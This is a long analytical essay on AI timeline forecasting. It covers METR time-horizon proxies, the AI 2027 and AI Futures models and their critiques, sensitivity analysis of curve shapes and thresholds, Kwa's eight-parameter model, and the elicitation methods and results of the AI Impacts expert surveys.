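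This agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the writer Ramez Naam argues that reliable performance on real work is growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. Another possible explanation is that researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. In either case, a threshold chosen for real work does not carry over to a proxy measured on clean tasks.

### The missing threshold

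The AI Futures Project built its 2025 model around METR's measurements and had to decide what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo first required an 80% horizon of three years. In early 2026 he cut this to one year, which the AI Futures Project explained was because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this cut brings the date forward by about six months if growth is exponential. His median moved by about a year and a half in the same update, so a considerable part of the change may have come from his revised opinion about the threshold.

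Perhaps no time horizon on METR's tasks, not even ten years, would guarantee an Automated Coder. An AI could complete a year-long task with clear instructions and automatic scoring and still be unable to replace engineers who have to work out what their colleagues want.

The horizon could also become infinite. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that AIs will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so no task length would mark the limit of what they can do. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so a forecaster who thinks the milestone requires an infinite horizon needs a different curve.

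Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called these "huge weaknesses" and added two other proxies. The model can now use any of the three to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give them:

| Proxy | Can people measure it? | Is the threshold known? |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes, though badly beyond a day or so | No; perhaps no finite value is enough |
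| Coding uplift | Poorly; much of the evidence comes from surveys | Roughly; 20x to 32x |
| Company revenue | Yes, in dollars | No; a guess |

### Coding uplift

In the simple version of the uplift model, Kokotajlo's medians put the Automated Coder about 4.2 doublings of (uplift − 1), or 21 months, after mid-August 2026. On the way there, the model makes predictions that anyone with good data could check:

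| Date | Uplift − 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| Mid-January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| Mid-June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| Mid-November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| Mid-April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

Halfway through the wait, engineers would be only about five times as fast as they would be without AI.

Uplift has a better threshold than the time horizon because it measures the same thing as the milestone, the value of AI to a software team. Doubling the uplift threshold from 20x to 40x would move the forecast date only about five months later. Doubling a time-horizon threshold adds a similar amount, but people's guesses about the right horizon differ by many more doublings.

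Its weakness is that it is hard to measure. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated the speedup from the latest model at up to 12x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little thought into them.

The full model reaches the threshold indirectly. It treats coding as many tasks of varying difficulty, and the share AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve as their capability grows. The modellers set the top of this curve above 100%, because a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some work that people did better.

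Three inputs determine the curve. The first two are the present uplift and whether the tasks become automatable all at once or leave a long tail of hard ones. The third used to be the capability level of an Automated Coder, which the forecaster had to derive from a guess about time horizons. In the uplift version, the forecaster instead enters the present growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates the capability level. This calculation also gives the full model's threshold of 32x.

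The full model also accounts for changes in the supply of computing power and AI's contribution to research. Its uplift curve is nearly exponential until the Automated Coder is near, then steepens.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of the three proxies to measure. An early version of the method extrapolated the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reached $100 trillion at the end of 2031. That would be most of the world's economic output, and AI would presumably be doing most of the work by then.

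The 2026 version links revenue to capability. The leading developer's revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model extends that relationship to the revenue the forecaster expects at the time of the Automated Coder. Unlike a plain trend over time, this link allows for a slower supply of computing power or faster AI research.

Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much of its computing power a company sells rather than keeps for research. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by assuming revenue is now growing 5-fold to 7-fold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years. They make no similar correction to the revenue threshold, because no company has had an Automated Coder. At their assumed growth rates, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

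### Three months later

Even with the new proxies, the model did not predict what METR reported in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They responded with several more proxies for the Superhuman AI Researcher. One was research taste, for which the best human researcher is a natural threshold. Extending its recent growth in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Another was the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

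They also used the full model but kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the speedup, which gave a median of February 2027. That is earlier than any of the simple methods gave, partly because most of the remaining futures start with AIs whose research taste is already about as good as a median researcher's.

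## How parameters and curve shapes move the date

The AI Futures Project could select the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate because its model generates thousands of them through Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each input a range of plausible values. A computer then draws one value for every input, runs the equations and records when the milestone arrives. It repeats this several thousand times, and the share of runs that reach the milestone by 2030 is the model's probability that the milestone arrives by then.

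More runs reduce the noise in that share, but not the uncertainty about the inputs. The standard error of a probability near 50% is 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 runs and would be 0.05 with a million.

The spread of the dates reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into the equations. It does not include structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves, unless the forecaster writes several sets of equations and decides how often the computer uses each.

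The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 does include several curve shapes. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. In the simpler of their two methods, the 80% time horizon grows until it reaches a threshold:

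| Input | Middle value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Threshold (Eli Lifland) | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Threshold (Nikola Jurkovic) | 1.5 months of work | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

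Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. The model then speeds up all three curves to allow for AI's help with AI research.

### A curve with a date for infinity

In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If T0 is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, the doublings take T0, T0(1 − α), T0(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and its first n terms add up to

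t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T0 ÷ α. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. With T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this happens 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The starting horizon and the threshold do not appear in T0 ÷ α, so changing them cannot move that date.

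Lifland and Jurkovic count only working time, at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is therefore 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, or 10 doublings away. Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings away. Without the research speedups and the two smaller adjustments, the waits from March 2025 are:

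| Shape of the curve | Wait for 1.5 months of work | Wait for 10 years of work | Wait for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months | Never |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | 20 months | 22 months | 22.5 months |

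The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the date by 28 months if growth is exponential, but by only 8 months on the superexponential curve they used. How much the vague threshold matters therefore depends on the shape of the curve. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold, from one month to 1,200 years, gives a 62-month range of dates on the exponential curve and a 13-month range on the superexponential one.

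Lifland thought that real coding work, timed on the best engineers, would require a horizon of about six months. He raised this to ten years to correct for METR's cleaner tasks and its way of timing people. The correction adds 19 months to the exponential forecast and less than 5 months to the superexponential one.

### Finding the inputs that matter

The simplest sensitivity test changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. With exponential growth and Lifland's threshold, the base case is 73 months:

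| Input changed | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 41 months | 147 months |
| Threshold, 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 months | 104 months |
| Shape, from 10% less to 10% more time per doubling | 37 months | 168 months |

The results depend on the base case. With a superexponential base case, the threshold row would run only from 28 to 41 months. A one-at-a-time test cannot show this interaction because it never changes the curve shape and the threshold together.

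Variance-based indices can. Let Y be the date and X_i one of the inputs. The first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average date over all the runs that share a particular value of X_i. If that average moves a lot as X_i changes, the input explains much of the variance. The total index also counts every interaction that involves X_i:

S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[Y | every input except X_i]) ÷ Var(Y)

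Suppose the only doubts are whether growth is exponential or superexponential and which of the two thresholds is right, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The waits are 45 and 73 months with exponential growth and 29 and 37 months with superexponential growth, with an overall average of 46 and a variance of 275. The averages for the two shapes are 59 and 33 months, each 13 months from the overall average, so shape explains 13² = 169 of the variance, or 61%. The averages for the two thresholds are 37 and 55 months, each 9 months from the overall average, so the threshold explains 9² = 81, or 29%. The remaining 25, or 9%, comes from the interaction. The total indices are 71% for shape and 39% for the threshold, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

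This division works only if the inputs are independent, which is often unrealistic. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method adds up the time needed to cross seven gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. They correlated these times, since whatever makes one gap hard to cross may make the others hard too. The spread of the total depends heavily on this choice. With seven equally uncertain gaps, the standard deviation of the total would be 2.6 times that of a single gap if the times were independent, and seven times if they were perfectly correlated.

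Variance is undefined when some runs never reach the milestone, because there is then no average date. Suppose progress stalls permanently in 10% of runs. A modeller could assign those runs a distant date, but the result would depend on the date chosen. In the example above, stalling would explain two-thirds of the variance if the stalled runs were counted as 10 years, and more than 99% if they were counted as 75 years.

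The modeller should report percentiles or the probability of arrival by a given year instead. Three of the four combinations reach the milestone within four years, so the chance of arrival by then is 75% without the stall and 67.5% with it, whatever date the modeller assigns to the stalled runs. The index formula still works if Y is 1 for runs that reach the milestone by the chosen year and 0 for the rest.

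### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Every superexponential run used an α of 10%, and every run, whatever its curve shape, started from exactly 15 minutes. An input that never varies has a sensitivity index of zero, even if changing it would move the date a lot.

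The missing uncertainty about the starting horizon matters less than uncertainty about α. If the true starting horizon was half or double the stated one, the exponential date would move by one doubling time, or 4.5 months. But α directly sets the date when the horizon becomes infinite, and changing it by a few percentage points can move that date a lot, as the table of waits shows.

titotal also pointed out that the superexponential curve could start from a horizon of one nanosecond, with a threshold of a trillion years, and still reach the threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the full simulation. With a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

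The modellers replied in late 2025 that the test wrongly changes the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. In their view, how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start further back on the same curve. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it gives no reason to prefer an α of 10% to one of 5%.

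The result of a separate experiment by titotal is harder to rebut. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than an exponential. One was a version of the *AI 2027* curve with α at 8.4%, and the other, called "quadexp", never becomes infinite. They fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the *AI 2027* curve gave an infinite time horizon and quadexp gave a horizon of a few months.

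titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that could justify it, and noted when each would reach the two thresholds:

| Story | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and early data do not count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
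| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off after a last burst | Never | Never |

The modellers said they agreed with this part and liked it. The two fastest stories have since proved wrong, because METR's longest time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, even at a 50% success rate. The "new normal" story has fit later data well. METR put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025, and about 3.6 months in November 2026.

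That figure does not rule out superexponential growth. On the *AI 2027* curve without research speedups, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to 2.5 between March 2025 and November 2026, averaging 3.6 months. A steady exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced the same total growth over that period. Over the following ten months, the time horizon would grow about 29-fold on the superexponential curve and 7-fold on the exponential one. The two forecasts would then differ by a factor of four, but METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 13, so measuring one new model is unlikely to show whether growth is superexponential.

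### Bugs and repairs

titotal found an error by running the model backwards. The model contains a multiplier for how much AI speeds up software research, and in 2022 it came out at about 0.6. Taken literally, researchers would then have been slower with AI tools than with none.

The multiplier was supposed to rise smoothly from 1.1 at the start to 8.5, Lifland's estimate for the superhuman coder. The code increased the whole multiplier by a constant ratio, which made it 3.06 halfway. The modellers had meant to increase only the part above 1 in the same way, from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the multiplier 1.87 halfway and never lets it fall below 1. Fixing this pushed the median later by about nine months.

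Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a set of changes in May 2025. With all the corrections together, Lifland's median in the simpler method went from August 2027 to November 2029, and his chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In an appendix to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland lists how far the main changes of May 2025 moved that median:

| Change | Effect on the median |
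|---|---|
| Allowing for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Making superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about α | 1 month later |
| Raising software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

Uncertainty about α had almost no effect on the median, although titotal considered α one of the most important parameters. Both can be true because spreading a parameter on both sides of its old value makes some runs earlier and others later, which mainly widens the distribution. A sensitivity test based only on the median would not have shown this widening.

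The benchmark half of the second method had a different weakness, which was that it relied on a guess about where scores would level off. The modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate for the best human. They set the ceiling at about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. titotal replied that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. The simulation didn't use the fitted date anyway, but dates that each forecaster had entered. The modellers later agreed that fitting the curve had little point and dropped it.

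### The case for superexponential growth

The modellers moved further away from titotal on the shape of the curve. They now think they gave superexponential growth too little weight, partly because they expect AIs to eventually have an infinite time horizon.

This depends on how one scores the AI. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, without comparing this with how often people do. An AI could therefore beat every human at thousand-year projects and still fail at more than a fifth of them, so its 80% horizon would be finite. The modellers tried to answer this with a thought experiment about a human coder sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time others need for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which passes 80% once p reaches 1.6%. The coder would have to recognise the attempt that worked, and the failures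 would have to be independent, since extra attempts wouldn't help if they all failed for the same reason.

Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, growth could stay exponential until shortly before then, so a separate reason is needed to think the doublings are already getting easier. One argument is that very short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, while long ones depend more on planning, breaking up work and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can carry out a 100-year project already has most of the skills for a 500-year one. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples, and examples of short tasks are far more plentiful. An amateur with tutorials can do many one-week jobs, but a one-year job usually takes someone with years of experience.

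Neither side can test this yet, because Lifland expects, from his own programming experience, that the effect will become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and METR's longest measured horizon is still less than one working week. The recent speedup is weak evidence for the effect. Kokotajlo notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that other benchmarks sped up too, including some that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thought a likelier cause was the rapid growth of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which companies could not keep expanding at the same pace.

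Lifland also tried to estimate α from his intuition. He wrote down how hard various jumps in time horizon seemed to him before checking what values of α they implied. His answers suggested that the model's curve makes doublings easier too early, at short horizons. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept this one, with a middle value of 8% for α.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland put the chance of superexponential growth at about 90%. He said the two big limitations of forecasting from time horizons are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about the threshold.

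The 90% figure is not very informative without the spread of α, because growth counts as superexponential even if each doubling takes just 1% less time than the last. At that rate, the wait for Lifland's ten-year threshold falls only from 73 months to 68.

The weights on different curve shapes can also have a large effect on the median. In the simplified example with Lifland's threshold, his original weights of 45% superexponential, 45% exponential and 10% slower put the median at 73 months. Moving six percentage points from exponential to superexponential would bring it forward to 37 months. Uncertainty in the other inputs would smooth out this jump, but the forecast would still depend on a weight that comes largely from intuition.

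### A 21-year range from one setting

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, applies the same idea to effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the time horizon requires a fixed percentage less growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten, than the last. The horizon becomes infinite at a particular amount of effective compute. The date depends on how quickly companies reach that amount, so a chip shortage would delay it.

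According to Kwa, changing the percentage could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date corresponds to exponential growth, and the date could be even later because the model also allows doublings to get harder.

Kokotajlo got a much smaller effect from the same change. Switching to exponential growth while keeping his other settings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The thresholds explain at least part of the difference, because the threshold matters much more when growth is exponential, as in the simple example. Kokotajlo required a time horizon of three years, while Lifland's settings, which Kwa was apparently using, required about 125 years.

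Kokotajlo also questioned whether he should have kept the other settings fixed. With a more recent doubling time of about four months, even exponential growth gave 2030. A forecaster who changes their mind about the curve's shape has probably also changed their mind about what time horizons mean, and so has reason to reconsider the threshold too. Changing one setting at a time can therefore produce combinations that no forecaster would believe.

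The move from the old model to the new one gives a rough idea of how much the equations themselves matter. With Lifland's middle values and superexponential growth, the *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the delay of about five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
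| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Only the second and third rows are changes to the model's inputs. The other three years came from changes to the equations, including the bug fix. The old model's 80% interval included December 2031, but the new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median.

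### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the shape of the curve, so he built a model without them in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, needs 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development. The equations are

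R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^λ × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ (C × S))^v)

R is the rate of research, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. S is the efficiency of AI software, so C × S is effective compute. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The exponents λ and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, while β sets how much harder software becomes to improve.

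The equations form the same kind of loop as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with automation speeding up the research that leads to more automation. These are Kwa's inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1 ÷ v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β, the rising difficulty of research | 0.3 to 1 |
| λ + ζ, the combined returns to labour and computing power | 0.8 to 1 |
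| λ ÷ (λ + ζ), labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing |

Kwa calls these basically educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He also made some deliberately cautious choices. The model doesn't use the time horizon, so the shape of that curve cannot speed anything up, and f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

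The median date for 99% automation is about 2032. When Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random, β and the slowness of automation moved the median most. The rest had modest effects.

The equations show why. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute if 1 ÷ v is 1.5, and about a 240 million-fold increase if it is 4.2. Software efficiency, S, grows at the rate R × S^(−β), where R is the amount of research. After S increases tenfold, maintaining that rate takes twice as much research if β is 0.3 and ten times as much if β is 1.

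Labour's share has a limited effect. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but the exponent λ is at most 0.35, so this multiplies the rate of research by at most about 5. Meanwhile, computing power keeps growing, which speeds up research even where extra labour adds little.

If β is 0.9, the median is still 2034. It reaches 2036 only if 1 ÷ v is above 3.6. Kwa concluded from this and other variations that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

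Kwa's conclusion is stronger than his sensitivity analysis supports, because the analysis varies the parameters within one set of equations and none of its runs includes the wall that he makes an exception for. A member of the AI Futures team told him that the model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain.

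Kwa's date is close to the ones Lifland got from the larger model a few weeks earlier. This agreement shows that the 2032 date does not depend on superexponential time horizons. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because he based his model on the larger one and kept some of its assumptions. Kwa also thought it was probably impossible to test the model on data from before 2026, since AI had automated so little research before 2025.

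The milestone also puts a number on a vague threshold. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation would take another 30-fold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and about a 16,000-fold increase at the slow end. In the AI Futures Model, AI can take over all coding, so the last few tasks do not hold up progress in the same way, and no measurement of today's AI can show which model is right about them.

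### What a sensitivity report should show

A good sensitivity report gives the results for each curve shape separately before combining them, and lists the weights next to the combined forecast. Lifland did part of this in his May 2025 appendix to *Timelines Forecast*, where he published results without the superexponential curve, without the research speedups, and without either.

The report should vary every input over the range its forecaster finds plausible, because changing each by 10% would hide the difference between a well-measured quantity and a guess. It should list the inputs that stay fixed and any that move together. It should also vary curve shape and threshold in a single grid, since each changes the effect of the other. For each combination, it should give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles where they exist, the probability of arrival by a few fixed years, and the share of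 runs that never arrive.

Forecasters should also run the model backwards and compare the result with the past. This catches mistakes such as a research multiplier below 1, although, as the two fitted curves show, a good match does not prove that the equations are right.

Any curve in a chart should come from an actual run of the model. The best-known *AI 2027* chart showed a curve on which each doubling supposedly took 15% less time, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only a rough illustration. The modellers later found that a bug had also given it the wrong shape.

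Finally, the report should record how far each past change to the equations moved the median. Simulations cannot sample equations that nobody has written, so this record is some of the best evidence of how far the next revision might move the date. The two models published eight months apart in 2025 differed by about five years on the date of the superhuman coder.

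## Asking experts for dates and parameters

Many inputs to a timeline model, including the weight on each curve shape, are judgements. Surveys ask experts to judge the date directly. In both cases, someone has to turn a belief into a probability distribution, a process called elicitation.

### From three answers to a curve

Few people can draw their own cumulative curve, so survey respondents give a few points on it. They estimate either how likely the milestone is by a given year (the fixed-years form) or the year by which it reaches a given probability, such as 50% (the fixed-probability form). An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and so can combine the two forms.

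Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a gamma distribution to three points from each respondent. This is a family of right-skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The density at t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The divisor makes the total probability 1, and the area under the curve up to t is the chance of arrival by time t. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

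A curve with two adjustable parameters cannot fit every set of three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into thousands to one. Respondents never saw their curves, so they could not object. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

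A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent an answer of "never". Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years, which is later than any date that matters.

### Delphi, Sheffield and IDEA

Researchers in other fields have developed more careful ways to question experts. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts separately answer the same questions from a facilitator. The facilitator sends back an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity stops a senior expert from dominating, although experts may still move towards the middle simply because other experts' answers are there.

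In the Sheffield framework, a small group of experts practise on quantities with known answers, review the evidence and agree on exactly what they are estimating. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows them all, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on one curve, which should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator tells them what it implies, such as "this gives a 5% chance before 2028", and they adjust the curve if that sounds wrong.

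IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a probability that the true value lies within that range. The group then compares answers, partly to check whether everyone read the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

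The survey by Grace and colleagues used private answers and written definitions. Its designers tested new questions in interviews and registered their analysis plan in advance. The survey had no training, discussion, second round or feedback, so a researcher who misread a definition was unlikely to find out. Discussion among thousands of people would be hard to organise, but software could easily show respondents their own curves.

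### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, has run it four times. For the 2023 wave, it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The journal version of the paper reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of respondents was reasonably representative, but people with unusual timelines may still have been more willing to answer.

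The survey asks for the dates of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Both questions exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and tell respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents in 2023, and the FAOL question had 774. Grace and colleagues averaged the fitted curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. The average reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

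| Wave | HLMI, 50% | Wait for HLMI | FAOL, 50% | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 56 years |

The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to come from the sample's expansion from two venues to six, because researchers from the original two venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

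The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts ran this newest wave of the survey in December 2024 and published the answers 21 months later, in September 2026. The response rate was 10%, down from the 21% that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports for the first wave. Portfolio says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

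### Two ways to ask for the same curve

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave half the respondents the fixed-years form and half the fixed-probability form. Their combined forecasts for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years with the first form and 17 years with the second. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show that the difference was there before anyone fitted a curve:

| Median answer | First point | Second point | Third point |
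|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probability | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL, fixed probability | 10% in 40 years | 50% in 70 years | 90% in 100 years |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% in 10 years | 2% in 20 years | 10% in 50 years |

The HLMI rows suggest one reason. In the fixed-probability form, respondents give a year by which they would be 90% sure of HLMI. Someone with serious doubts can write "never", but most people gave a number, and the median was 50 years. In the fixed-years form, the same person can give probabilities no higher than 50% without saying what happens later. Respondents may also stay close to the numbers each form shows them.

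Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines two quite different sets of answers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites this effect as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. That is a good reason to distrust the exact year, but the trend between waves is more trustworthy. AI Impacts used both forms each time, and in 2023 even the form that produces later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022.

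### The 69-year gap

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and do not know the cause, but their data make some explanations less likely than others.

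Curve fitting cannot be the main cause, because the raw medians in the fixed-probability form were already 20 and 70 years.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but fear of a war or a collapse is unlikely to be the only reason respondents put FAOL later. In the fixed-years form, the average chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, and within 20 years it was 34.7% and 12.3%. If disruption alone explained these differences, it would have to prevent automation in about two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have happened, over both periods. A risk of disruption should build up over time, so respondents would need to expect nearly all of it in the first decade, which few people can have believed.

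The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work in a way that "task" did not, but this does not seem to fit their answers to an earlier question. Before the FAOL question, respondents named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare, which includes some physical work, with 56.

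Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. Sarma and colleagues, who are professional analysts, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment", although the question expressly rules that out. Researchers filling in a long survey for $50 could easily have made the same mistake.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The FAOL group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would take especially long to automate. Thinking of that job may have made "all occupations" seem a more demanding standard. The HLMI question set an equally demanding standard, "every task", but did not ask respondents to think of the hardest task.

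Other evidence also suggests that respondents pay more attention to the general idea than to the definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is far easier than doing every task, but the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 waves of the AI Impacts survey.

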